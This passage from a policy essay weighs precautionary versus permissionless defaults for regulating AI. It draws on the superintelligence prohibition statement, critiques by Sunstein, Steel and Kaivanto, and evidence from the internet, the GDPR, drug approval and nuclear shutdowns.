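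It therefore matters who has to produce the evidence. EU law requires companies to show that medicines, pesticides and food additives are safe before selling them. For most other products, consumers and their associations have to show that there is a danger, according to *The precautionary principle*, a summary on the EU's legal website, EUR-Lex. Officials can shift the burden to the producer of a particular product when they take a precautionary measure, but the European Commission says this "cannot be made a general rule". The Commission's position is therefore between the Rio Declaration, which doesn't assign the burden of proof, and the Wingspread Statement, which always puts it on the proponent of an activity.

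### A prohibition until scientists agree

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, proposed a much stronger rule for AI. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which Hardin (2026), writing for the institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* puts their number at more than 50,000.

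The signatories want the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in".

Signatories describe the proposal differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and signatory, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasts it with the temporary pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. The disagreement is partly about whether developers will be able to meet the conditions. If they can do so within a few years, the prohibition works like a safety requirement, but if they never can, it is a permanent ban.

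The petition differs greatly from the Commission's procedure, as the four parts of a default show. The trigger is a level of capability, so nobody has to evaluate a particular system first. The burden of proof is on whoever wants to build superintelligence, and the standard of proof is a consensus of scientists. Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer who signed, seems to want an even higher standard, since he says scientists must work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". The interim rule forbids development as well as sale. There is no step at which officials compare milder measures or weigh the prohibition's drawbacks, though one would not expect a full procedure in a one-sentence petition.

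The condition about public support doesn't depend on evidence of safety. Even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence would be safe, the prohibition would continue until the public accepted it. The Commission also thinks the acceptable level of risk is a political question, but it leaves the decision to officials. The Statement doesn't specify how anyone would measure public support, or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Hardin reports a poll by the institute in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll shows public support for the first condition, but not what would satisfy the second.

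Scientists would also have to reach their consensus without building superintelligence. They could use theory and experiments on weaker systems, which the signatories don't want to stop. But they would have to agree on whether results from weaker systems carry over to superintelligence.

### Whether international law already requires precaution

The lawyers Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it could cause human extinction. They derive this duty from the precautionary principle combined with the right to life. In their view, the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and now covers any threat to human existence, even if scientists disagree about how likely it is. The right to life in human rights law, they say, obliges states to protect people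 as well as to refrain from killing them.

The first step is disputed. The European Commission accepted it in 2000, calling the principle a "full-fledged and general principle of international law", but it had an interest in saying so because it was defending Europe's right to set stricter standards than its trading partners. A 1997 legal study that Sunstein quotes found opinion divided. He also quotes John Graham, who oversaw federal regulation at the White House and in 2002 compared a universal precautionary principle to a unicorn. Graham said the United States supported precautionary approaches but recognised no such principle. Druzin and his co-authors acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content.

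Even if the duty exists, it may not require much. The Rio Declaration's wording rules out one excuse for delay, but it does not settle whether a state should license AI models, ban some of them or only collect reports from developers. The Commission counts a research programme as a possible precautionary measure, so a government that funded some safety research could claim to have complied. The argument is therefore more useful for criticising a state that does nothing than for choosing between policies.

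### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle and calls the Commission's guidelines "generally quite sensible". His main criticism of them is that they put the protection of health ahead of economic considerations. He argues that a tiny improvement in health wouldn't justify an enormous cost, and that large costs can themselves damage health. He argues mainly against a stronger principle, which calls for regulation of any possible danger to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He says this principle "leads in no direction at all" because regulation creates possible risks too, so the principle forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between.

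Regulation can create a risk by depriving people of something useful. Requiring long trials before a medicine goes on sale protects patients from unsafe drugs, but other patients may die waiting for a drug that would have helped them. Regulation can also lead people to replace one danger with another. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, which contributes to global warming.

Sunstein gives the example of a proposal to lower the limit on arsenic in American drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. The change would have cost over \$200 million a year, and estimates of the lives it would save ranged from about 5 to 112 a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency said that the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, and that their customers had dug private wells with worse water. Someone determined to avoid every possible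 risk from arsenic would therefore have to oppose both the old limit and the new one.

Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they see only some of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than gains they never receive, trust nature more than technology, and pay most attention to dangers that come easily to mind. He also discusses most people's preference for losing \$20 for certain over a 1% chance of losing \$1,980, even though the gamble's average loss is slightly smaller, at \$19.80. This preference, which also leads people to buy insurance, doesn't help them choose when each option carries a small chance of disaster, even if it might seem to support precaution.

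The objection applies to AI restrictions that are defended with the general rule that any possible catastrophe must be prevented. A halt to frontier AI might delay a treatment for a deadly disease or allow a less careful developer to take the lead. These are also possible catastrophes, so the rule would forbid both halting frontier AI and releasing it. The Statement on Superintelligence doesn't have this defect, because it calls for a prohibition on one specific activity. The prohibition could still do more harm than good, but a government that adopted it would know what to forbid.

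### Narrower principles and the consistency test

Philosophers have tried several ways of rescuing the principle from contradiction. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, rejects three of them before offering his own:

- Some philosophers would ignore any threat whose evidence falls below a minimum threshold. Steel replies that the side effects of a precaution can pass the threshold too, and the contradiction then returns.
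- Per Sandin argues that a precaution always concerns a particular danger. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics is taking a precaution against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel sees no good reason to leave a plausible and serious harm out of the decision.
- Others say that it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it, so the harm from a technology counts for more than the harm from going without it. But a government that regulates is also doing something, and it is responsible for any harm its regulation causes.

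Steel's own solution, like Randall's formula, leaves blanks for the threat, the evidence and the remedy. Each way of filling them in gives a different version. One version might require a ban if irreversible harm is merely possible, while another might require a substitute, where feasible, if there is some scientific evidence of such harm. Officials can choose a version to suit the case, but their choice must be proportionate, which Steel breaks into two tests. Under the consistency test, the version that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Under the efficiency test, officials should prefer the cheapest of the precautions that pass.

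Suppose a government adopts a rule to restrict any activity if there is some scientific evidence that it could lead to catastrophe, and considers banning nuclear power. If the country would burn coal instead, and there is scientific evidence that burning coal could contribute to a climate catastrophe, the rule also counts against the ban. Now suppose the government considers a carbon tax. Steel cites estimates that an effective tax would reduce global output by 1% to 3.5% by 2050. He doesn't regard that as a catastrophe, whereas climate change could severely harm many millions of people, so the tax passes the consistency test. The government could also test a different precaution for nuclear power, such as stricter reactor standards.

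This answers the charge of contradiction, but the result depends on what counts as a catastrophe. A review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that he leaves this term and "irreversible" unclear and doesn't explain how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. The problem is serious for AI. If a ten-year halt delayed cures that would have saved millions of lives, it would fail the test for someone who calls those deaths a catastrophe but pass for someone who reserves the word for sudden disasters. They would need to agree on how bad the outcomes are before the test could help them.

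Another way to avoid contradiction is to limit the principle to specified threats. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik would require only reasonable measures against threats that are both plausible and serious. He expects the measures to be effective, proportionate and worth their cost, so a precaution that creates a larger danger would fail his test. Others restrict the principle to catastrophes, where some would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), an article in *Risk Analysis*, describes a common view that the principle applies only when nobody can assign probabilities or build an accurate predictive model.

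That last restriction avoids some contradictions, because precautions often have well-known side effects, which the restricted principle doesn't cover. But a regulator still has to consider them. If a ban on an uncertain danger would predictably kill a thousand people, those deaths should count in the decision even if they count under a different rule. The restricted principle is therefore coherent, but it isn't enough to decide whether a precaution is justified.

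The weak principle survives Sunstein's objection. So does a strong rule against a named threat, if the rule's supporters compare the threat with the harm their remedy could do. A general duty to prevent every possible harm doesn't survive. Sunstein suggests that officials should match their response to the evidence: weak evidence might justify more research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence a restriction.

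Critics sometimes reply that the weak principle is then too obvious to be worth stating. Sunstein calls it a truism but thinks it useful, because some people do demand certainty. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem. The weak principle also conflicts with the stricter of Thierer's two standards, under which regulators need clear evidence of actual harm. Someone who accepts the Rio wording for AI can't insist on that evidence before acting when the possible damage is serious or irreversible and a cost-effective measure is available.

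Steel wants precaution to influence scientific methods as well as political decisions, and the reviewer objects that this could count the same harm two or three times. If scientists lean towards finding a crop dangerous, and regulators then judge their report by a cautious rule chosen under a cautious general policy, the crop may never be assessed fairly. Letting the seriousness of possible errors affect the decision at only one point could avoid this.

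### One threshold for both principles

In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025), Kim Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, proposes a model that does this. He borrows it from signal detection theory, which studies how to tell a signal from background noise, and uses it to argue that weak forms of the two principles are compatible.

Since 2013 the European Regulation and Innovation Forum, an industry group, has promoted an innovation principle that asks EU institutions to assess and address the effects of every proposed regulation on innovation. Kaivanto reads this narrowly as a weak innovation principle, under which officials only have to count the benefits that people would lose if a regulation turned out to be a mistake. Officials may then allow a technology before its safety is certain, just as the weak precautionary principle lets them restrict one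 before its danger is certain. On a wider reading, officials must prevent every negative effect on innovation, so no gain in safety could justify a regulation that hinders it. Kaivanto excludes that reading, along with the strongest precautionary principles, because each treats one kind of error as infinitely bad and makes trade-offs impossible.

Suppose a regulator gives every AI tool that recommends drug doses a safety test with a single score. Harmful tools tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting a particular score from a harmful tool divided by the probability of getting it from a harmless one. A ratio of 5 means that the score is five times as likely if the tool is harmful. To keep the average cost of errors as low as possible, the regulator should restrict a tool when

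$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{P(\text{harmless})}{P(\text{harmful})}\times\frac{F}{M}.$$

The probabilities are the regulator's estimates from before the test. $F$ is the extra cost of a false alarm compared with correctly allowing a harmless tool, and $M$ is the extra cost of a missed danger compared with correctly restricting a harmful one. This is the earlier rule, $p > F/(F+M)$, with $p$ updated to reflect the test.

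To turn the rule into a cut-off score, suppose that the scores of harmless tools follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful tools follow the same curve with a mean of $d$. The larger $d$ is, the better the test separates them. If $k$ is the right-hand side of the inequality, the regulator should restrict every tool that scores above

$$x^* = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{\ln k}{d}.$$

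Suppose one tool in ten is harmful, harmful tools score one standard deviation higher on the test on average than harmless ones, and a missed danger is as bad as a false alarm. Then $k = 0.9/0.1 = 9$, and the cut-off is $0.5 + \ln 9$, or about 2.70. Only 4.5% of harmful tools and 0.35% of harmless ones score that high. If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, $k$ falls to 0.09 and the cut-off to about −1.91. The regulator then restricts 99.8% of harmful tools and 97% of harmless ones. The table also shows results for a better test and for a missed danger that is worse than a false alarm by a factor between 1 and 100.

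| Cost of a missed danger relative to a false alarm | Separation ($d$) | Harmful tools restricted | Harmless tools restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 4.5% | 0.35% |
| 9 times | 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 100 times | 1 | 99.8% | 97% |
| Equal | 3 | 78% | 1.3% |
| 9 times | 3 | 93% | 7% |
| 100 times | 3 | 99% | 24% |

With the weak test, the regulator allows almost everything when the two errors are equally bad and restricts almost everything when a missed danger is 100 times as bad. The test result rarely changes the decision, so the relative severity of the errors effectively determines the default. In both cases, using the weak test reduces the average harm from errors by only about 1%, compared with ignoring it and applying a general ban or a general permission, whichever does less harm. The better test reduces that harm by roughly two thirds.

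Kaivanto describes the possible outcomes as traffic lights. The light is red when the costs are so lopsided that practically any test result would lead to restriction, which is his version of the weak precautionary principle. It is green when practically any result would lead to permission, which is the weak innovation principle. In the amber range between them, he recommends waiting and monitoring because the evidence can still change the decision.

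The boundaries depend on how close to automatic a decision has to be. Kaivanto uses a tolerance of 0.004, which roughly means that fewer than 0.4% of results would change the decision. With the weak test and one harmful tool in ten, the light turns red when a missed danger is about 210 times as bad as a false alarm, and green when a false alarm is about 2.6 times as bad as a missed danger. With the better test, a missed danger would have to be more than two million times as bad as a false alarm for the light to turn red. The case for restricting a technology regardless of test results therefore depends on either a poor test or an extremely large potential loss.

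A test that can't separate the groups at all has no amber range. In this example, the regulator should then restrict every tool if a missed danger is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, and allow every tool if it is less than nine times as bad. Kaivanto uses this to explain why debates become polarised when people stop trusting scientists. If they treat the research as worthless, each side can rely only on its own view of how bad each kind of mistake would be, so one side demands a ban and the other demands no restrictions.

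The model also shows why ordinary scientific standards can be a poor guide to regulation. Researchers in many fields accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, whatever the consequences of being wrong. With the weak test, that standard would catch about 26% of harmful tools. This might be acceptable if the tools caused minor rashes, but not if they killed patients. Kaivanto describes the precautionary principle as a patch for this mismatch. He thinks a separate principle would be unnecessary if scientists reported probabilities and officials weighed them together with the consequences of each error.

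Some supporters of precaution will object that this turns the principle into a form of cost-benefit analysis. They have a point, but the model still allows restriction when harm is unlikely and unproven, which is what the Rio Declaration calls for. A more practical difficulty, which Kaivanto admits, is that opposing interest groups will contest the costs, the quality of the evidence and the tolerance. They can use the model to identify which of these they disagree about, but it can't settle the disagreement.

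### Why the measure has to be specific

Kaivanto argues that nobody can decide whether precaution is justified without specifying the precaution, because the costs of both errors depend on it. This lets him answer Sunstein's point about substitute risks. When governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to protect the ozone layer, manufacturers replaced them with chemicals that did less damage to ozone or none. Some substitutes were toxic to laboratory animals, and some cost many times as much as CFCs, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. In the model, such harms raise the cost of a false alarm and reduce the benefit of a correct restriction. Both changes make restriction harder to justify but don't rule it out.

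The choice of precaution can matter more than the test for requiring one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI model would help someone make a pathogen. If the danger is real, withholding the model would prevent 100 units of harm, after subtracting the value of its lost uses. If the danger isn't real, withholding it would lose 50 units of value. The expected gain is therefore 10 units and the expected loss is 45. Suppose a filter on detailed laboratory questions would prevent only 50 units of harm if the danger is real, but lose just 1 unit of value if it isn't. Its expected gain is 5 units and its expected loss is 0.9. On the same evidence, the regulator should require the filter and let the model go on sale.

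For a tool with one job, such as recommending drug doses, officials can list the likely errors and estimate the loss from each. They can also limit the first trials to a few hospitals, which limits the harm from a missed danger while they learn more. Regulatory sandboxes are based on this idea. Kaivanto thinks the method fails for general-purpose models because their uses are open-ended and their users include careless people and criminals. People can combine several AI tools to do something that none of them could do alone, and a model that runs on a private computer can easily cross borders. Nobody can list all the possible harms and remedies, so nobody can calculate the losses on which the threshold depends.

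A regulator can still apply the method to part of the problem, as with the pathogen filter, where there is one hazard and one remedy. Adding up such calculations won't show whether the whole model is safe, because they leave out harms nobody has listed. It also won't show what people would lose under a general ban, because that depends on benefits nobody has discovered yet.

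## What the record of past technologies shows

Older technologies give some idea of what people gained or lost under each default. Supporters of permissionless innovation cite the internet most often. Thierer (2025) told a congressional subcommittee that bipartisan decisions in the 1990s let digital technology be "born free", and that the United States leads almost every part of computing because of them. In other testimony that year, Thierer cited government estimates that the digital economy produced over \$4 trillion of gross output in 2022 and supported 8.9 million jobs. These estimates don't show how large the industry would have become under different laws.

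### How regulation opened the American internet

The freedom to build on the internet began with regulation of the telephone. For much of the twentieth century, AT&T ran most of the American telephone system and forbade customers to attach other companies' equipment. Thomas Carter sold a device called the Carterfone that connected two-way radios to telephone handsets. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AT&T couldn't ban it, and that customers could connect any equipment that didn't harm the network. AT&T then insisted on placing its own protective device between the network and other companies' equipment. In the 1970s the FCC replaced that requirement with technical standards. Any manufacturer could register and sell a product that met them, which later benefited makers of modems.

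The Carterfone decision shifted the burden of proof. Inventors had needed AT&T's consent to connect a device to the telephone network, but now anyone who wanted to keep a device off the network had to show that it did harm. It took a regulator, the FCC, to end a private company's control over which devices could connect. The FCC also kept a rule that devices be registered before connection, to address the one hazard that engineers could specify and test for.

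In the Computer Inquiries, a series of proceedings that began in 1966, the FCC considered how to treat companies that processed data over telephone lines. In 1980 it separated basic service, which only carries signals, from enhanced services, which also process them. It left enhanced services largely unregulated but required AT&T to sell basic transmission to its rivals on the same terms as to its own data business. Someone who started an internet service provider in 1993 therefore needed neither an FCC licence nor permission from the local telephone company, which had to carry the customers' calls. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, counts the regulation of AT&T, which ended in the company's breakup in 1984, among the cases where American regulation encouraged innovation.

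In 1995, a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy removed some offensive posts and so behaved like a publisher. This made it legally safer for a service to remove nothing. Congress reversed this in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. A service doesn't lose this protection by removing objectionable material in good faith. Section 230 doesn't cover federal crimes or intellectual property. For copyright, Congress passed a narrower protection in 1998, which a service keeps only if it takes down infringing material when the owner complains.

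In its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce of July 1997, the Clinton administration called for the private sector to lead and for governments to avoid undue restrictions on online trade. It wanted any necessary rules to be predictable, minimal, consistent and simple. The Framework was a policy statement, not a statute, so existing laws against fraud remained in force.

Section 230 is an awkward precedent for permissionless innovation. Thierer wants courts to deal with harm after the fact, but Section 230 stopped many people from suing the platforms that had spread harmful material. The success of American platforms is therefore evidence about open release with reduced liability, and a legislator who favours full liability can't assume that they would have grown as fast under it.

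### Whether the law made Silicon Valley

*How Law Made Silicon Valley* (Chander, 2014) makes the most direct case that these laws mattered. Chander argues that American judges and legislators deliberately reduced internet companies' legal risks in the 1990s, while Europe and Asia kept stricter rules on copyright, privacy and liability for users' posts.

He argues that liability rules mattered because of their effect on investors. He imagines a venture capital firm in about 2005 considering a money-losing start-up whose millions of users share text, photos and videos. If copyright owners could sue the company for what users upload, or if it had to check every post as a publisher would, damages and legal fees might wipe out a hundred-million-dollar investment. American investors had little reason to fear this, so more start-ups survived long enough to make a profit.

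Chander, whose research Google helped to fund, also reports that Google and Yahoo kept their search servers outside Japan because they worried that Japanese copyright law made search engines illegal, and that a Japanese computer science professor advised his students to publish their software abroad. These examples show that the law influenced particular decisions, but they are weaker evidence about whole industries because the countries he compares differ in many other ways. He warns that what works in one country may fail in another. Federal law was also the same in Boston and Silicon Valley, so he attributes the companies' concentration in California to the usual factors, such as universities and venture capital.

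*Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026) points out that EU law also exempts platforms from liability for users' content, but under more conditions than American law. Chander is therefore comparing stronger and weaker protection for platforms, not protection and its absence. He also thinks the American choice left people with weaker privacy and fewer remedies against platforms.

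### What the GDPR did to apps and investment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a closer test because it took effect on a known date, 25 May 2018. It restricts what companies may do with personal data and lets regulators fine them up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. But it doesn't require developers to get approval before launching an app. Studies of the GDPR therefore measure the burden of strict rules, and the burden of a licensing system could be larger or smaller.

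*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. About a third of all apps disappeared in the three quarters around that date. Most users probably lost little, because those apps together had only 3.3% of the market.

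The fall in new apps was more costly. The researchers compared apps of the same age that developers had launched before and after the GDPR:

| Measure | Change after the GDPR |
|---|---|
| Number of new apps | −47.2% |
| New apps that reached 10,000 installations | −43.7% |
| New apps that reached 100,000 installations | −40.0% |
| Use of new apps, relative to the number of Android users | −45.3% |

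App launches and app use fell by nearly the same proportion after the GDPR. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, the GDPR would mainly have deterred the ones that few people wanted, and use would have fallen much less than launches. The finding therefore supports the argument that nobody knows which experiments will be worthwhile until somebody tries them, although the smaller fall in very popular apps suggests that developers could predict success a little. Using a model in which apps partly substitute for one another, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the GDPR would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%.

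The GDPR protects EU residents wherever the developer lives, so there was no proper control group. Among developers in the EU, 42.1% of apps left Google's store in the following year. In six distant countries, including India, Japan and Israel, the figure ranged from 37.7% to 50%. The GDPR may have driven out apps everywhere, but there may also have been another cause. Google was removing outdated and poor-quality apps around the same time, and the total number of apps in Apple's store did not fall comparably. However, apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps that didn't (29.7% against 15.6%), which suggests that the GDPR played some part.

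The result for new apps is more reliable, because launches also fell by half on Apple's store, which Google's clean-up didn't affect. Launches on both stores started to fall before the law took effect, perhaps because developers were anticipating it or because the market was maturing anyway. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. These answers show that the GDPR had some effect, but not that it halved the number of new apps. The survey also left out developers who had already gone out of business.

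The estimated 32% loss doesn't count any privacy benefit that consumers don't notice. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission fell from about half before the GDPR to about 44% afterwards, partly because of an existing trend. Someone who values privacy highly could accept every figure in the study and still support the law.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in the EU and the United States between January 2014 and April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States after the GDPR took effect. The relative fall was about 31% for businesses that depended more on data, and the effects were largest in the first six months.

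A relative fall could also occur without anyone withdrawing from Europe, if American investors became more enthusiastic about American start-ups. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarises a later study of 97,717 deals that therefore separated investors by origin. The number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to deals in the United States, and the amount invested fell by 13%. The researchers found no statistically significant fall among EU investors, and the American withdrawal eased over time. Two of the researchers acknowledge support from the Data Catalyst Institute.

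*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of that study, uses a stricter design called a triple difference. It compares industries that rely heavily on personal data with industries that don't, in both Europe and the United States, before and after the GDPR. An American boom that lifted both kinds of industry equally would cancel out. In the data-reliant European industries, financing rounds with American investors and no EU investor fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups.

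This is good evidence that the GDPR changed who invested in European companies. It doesn't show that total investment fell by a fifth, because some Americans joined European partners instead of investing alone. The share of European deals that included both American and European investors rose by 37 percentage points, as NBER reports. Some companies gained from the law. European start-ups in privacy and security received 50% more investments a month after the EU announced it, according to AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR*, though there were too few to make up for the losses elsewhere.

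### Other reasons why Europe fell behind

Amazon and Google were world leaders long before the GDPR took effect in 2018, so it can't explain why they are American. Europe had a data protection directive from 1995, but CEPA notes that European officials recognised the internet's importance early, in the mid-1990s, and that Europe's rush to regulate technology came in the last two decades.

European companies account for less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies for 73%, according to figures Bradford cites. She attributes most of this gap to other causes, beginning with the fragmented European market. When Amazon started as an online bookshop, it could sell in English to the whole United States, whereas a European rival would have faced many languages and different national laws. European start-ups can often raise early funding at home but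 struggle to raise the larger sums they need later. American pension funds and universities have been freer to invest in risky companies.

Bradford adds that European bankruptcy law punishes failure more severely, which discourages founders from very risky ventures. The United States has also attracted more foreign talent, and she cites a study in which 55% of America's billion-dollar start-ups had at least one immigrant founder. California, unlike several EU countries, doesn't enforce clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor, so engineers carry what they've learned from one company to the next.

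Her argument shows that Europe could have fallen behind even with American technology law. It can't show that technology law contributed nothing, because she doesn't measure how much each cause contributed. The causes are also hard to separate. In Chander's account, American investors were willing to pay for growth partly because of protection from lawsuits, and the GDPR studies suggest that privacy rules affect where they invest. Permissive laws may therefore be part of the reason a country has deep capital markets.

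Governments also contributed in ways that neither default describes. Margaret O'Mara's history of Silicon Valley, discussed in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Silicon Valley*, emphasises the role of federal money in the region's rise. In the 1990s the EU required mobile networks to use one technical standard, GSM, while the United States let several compete. Nokia and Ericsson had worked closely on GSM, and Meyers and de Streel credit the mandate with making the two companies world leaders in network equipment. Meyers and de Streel, whose project's supporters included Amazon and Microsoft, conclude that the effect of regulation on innovation depends on its design, and that digital rules have often failed to produce strong European companies.

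### Harms that appeared years later

Some of the internet's harms became visible only after companies had grown around the practices that caused them. In the mid-2010s, a personality quiz on Facebook collected data about the people who took it and their friends, and the data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The public learned the scale of this in 2018, when Facebook said that up to 87 million people might have been affected. The Federal Trade Commission fined the company \$5 billion the next year. Facebook also admitted in 2018 that it hadn't done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar, whose army had driven hundreds of thousands of Rohingya out of the country a year earlier.

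After-the-fact rules worked in the first case to the extent that a regulator identified the company and the company paid. But the response came several years after the data had leaked, and nobody could recall the copies. The deaths in Myanmar could not be undone either. The internet's harms have mostly been recoverable in the sense that the rules and the product could still be changed for everyone else.

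### Missed dangers and false alarms

The European Environment Agency's two *Late lessons from early warnings* reports, from 2001 and 2013, describe long delays in acting on warnings. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, warned about asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain didn't ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. From the 1940s, doctors prescribed a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages. A controlled trial in 1953 found that it didn't work, but many doctors went on prescribing it. In 1971 researchers linked DES to a rare cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it.

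DES is an easy case for precaution. Once the trial had shown no benefit, patients would have lost almost nothing if doctors had stopped prescribing it over a false alarm, so even weak evidence of harm would have justified stopping. Asbestos was a harder case because it was cheap and protected buildings from fire. Even so, the case for acting early was strong once doctors had seen many sick workers, though builders would have had to pay for substitutes.

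The 2001 report has a serious selection problem. Its fourteen case studies are about dangers that people recognised too late, so readers already know that the warnings were right. Suppose that scientists raise 1,000 warnings, of which 50 turn out to be correct, and governments ignore 20 of those 50. A book about the 20 would make ignoring a warning look like a reliable way to cause a disaster, although 95% of the warnings were wrong. To judge a policy of acting on early warnings, one would need a sample of warnings chosen before anyone knew the outcomes.

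Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the 2013 report tries to supply the missing half. They collected 88 cases that critics of precaution had described as false alarms and checked them one by one. Only four met their definition:

- In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- American products containing saccharin, a sweetener, carried a cancer warning for over twenty years because of tumours in rats, which later research showed were not a guide to the risk for people.
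- Governments restricted the use of radiation to preserve food.
- American authorities feared a repeat of southern corn leaf blight, a disease that had destroyed much of the 1970 maize crop.

The other cases were real risks, risks still being studied, alarms that never led to regulation, or choices between one risk and another. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, and that fear of false alarms shouldn't prevent precaution.

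The review of 88 alleged overreactions, which confirmed only 4, is a good reason to distrust lists of such cases. But the 88 cases are accusations, not a sample of precautionary measures, so the review doesn't show that only 4 in 88 measures are mistaken. Its strict definition of an overreaction also excludes cases in which scientists remain unsure. Even a correct warning can lead to a bad regulation if the replacement is more dangerous than what it replaces.

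The swine flu case is also unusual because the precaution was to give people a new product quickly. Some of those who received the vaccine developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, and some died. A rule of acting early against every serious threat would have favoured the vaccination programme, while a rule of proving each new product safe might have delayed it.

### What drug approval prevented and what it cost

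A list of false alarms also leaves out useful drugs that never reached the market, so economists have to estimate what patients lost.

American drug law changed because of thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe defects, often missing or shortened limbs. In the United States, a 1938 law required companies to submit evidence that a drug was safe, but let them start selling it after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the thalidomide application for the FDA, found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more. The FDA had still not approved the drug when its German manufacturer withdrew it in Germany in late 1961. The FDA later counted 17 affected births in the United States, where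 doctors had received samples for trials.

Congress responded in 1962 with a stricter law. Before selling a new drug, a company now had to provide substantial evidence that it worked, in addition to evidence that it was safe, and wait for the FDA to approve it. The law thus raised the standard of proof and changed the interim rule, so a company could no longer begin sales simply because the FDA had not objected.

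In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) used the years before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the new law, and found that the actual number had fallen by more than half. He also found that the benefits patients lost were much larger than the money they saved by not buying ineffective drugs. On balance, he estimated, the law harmed consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

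Kelsey stopped thalidomide under the older law, so the case doesn't refute this estimate. Peltzman was mainly measuring the effect of requiring proof that drugs work, and safety and effectiveness could in principle have separate rules. A legislature that wants to prevent another thalidomide needs good safety tests and enough time to read the results, but not necessarily the 1962 standard for effectiveness.

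The decline in new drugs had other causes too. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which didn't adopt the same law, and found that the productivity of drug research fell in both countries. It fell further in the United States, and they attributed a substantial part of the difference to regulation. Comparing the two countries is more informative than looking at American history alone, because a shortage of easy discoveries could have slowed research in both.

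The heart drug practolol shows why it is hard to count the errors. In the early 1970s it was available in Britain but not in the United States, and the pharmacologist William Wardell argued that it could save thousands of American lives a year. British doctors then discovered that long-term use could severely damage the eyes and abdomen, and the manufacturer withdrew the tablets. Some Americans may have died of heart attacks because they didn't have the drug, while others avoided injuries that the original trials hadn't revealed.

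### Nuclear shutdowns in Japan and Germany

Caution can also cause harm when governments withdraw a technology that people already use. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan's other reactors gradually stopped operating. Utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead, which made electricity more expensive, and households used less of it. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) compares cold-weather deaths in regions with larger and smaller price increases. It estimates that higher prices caused at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities, which contain only 28% of Japan's population.

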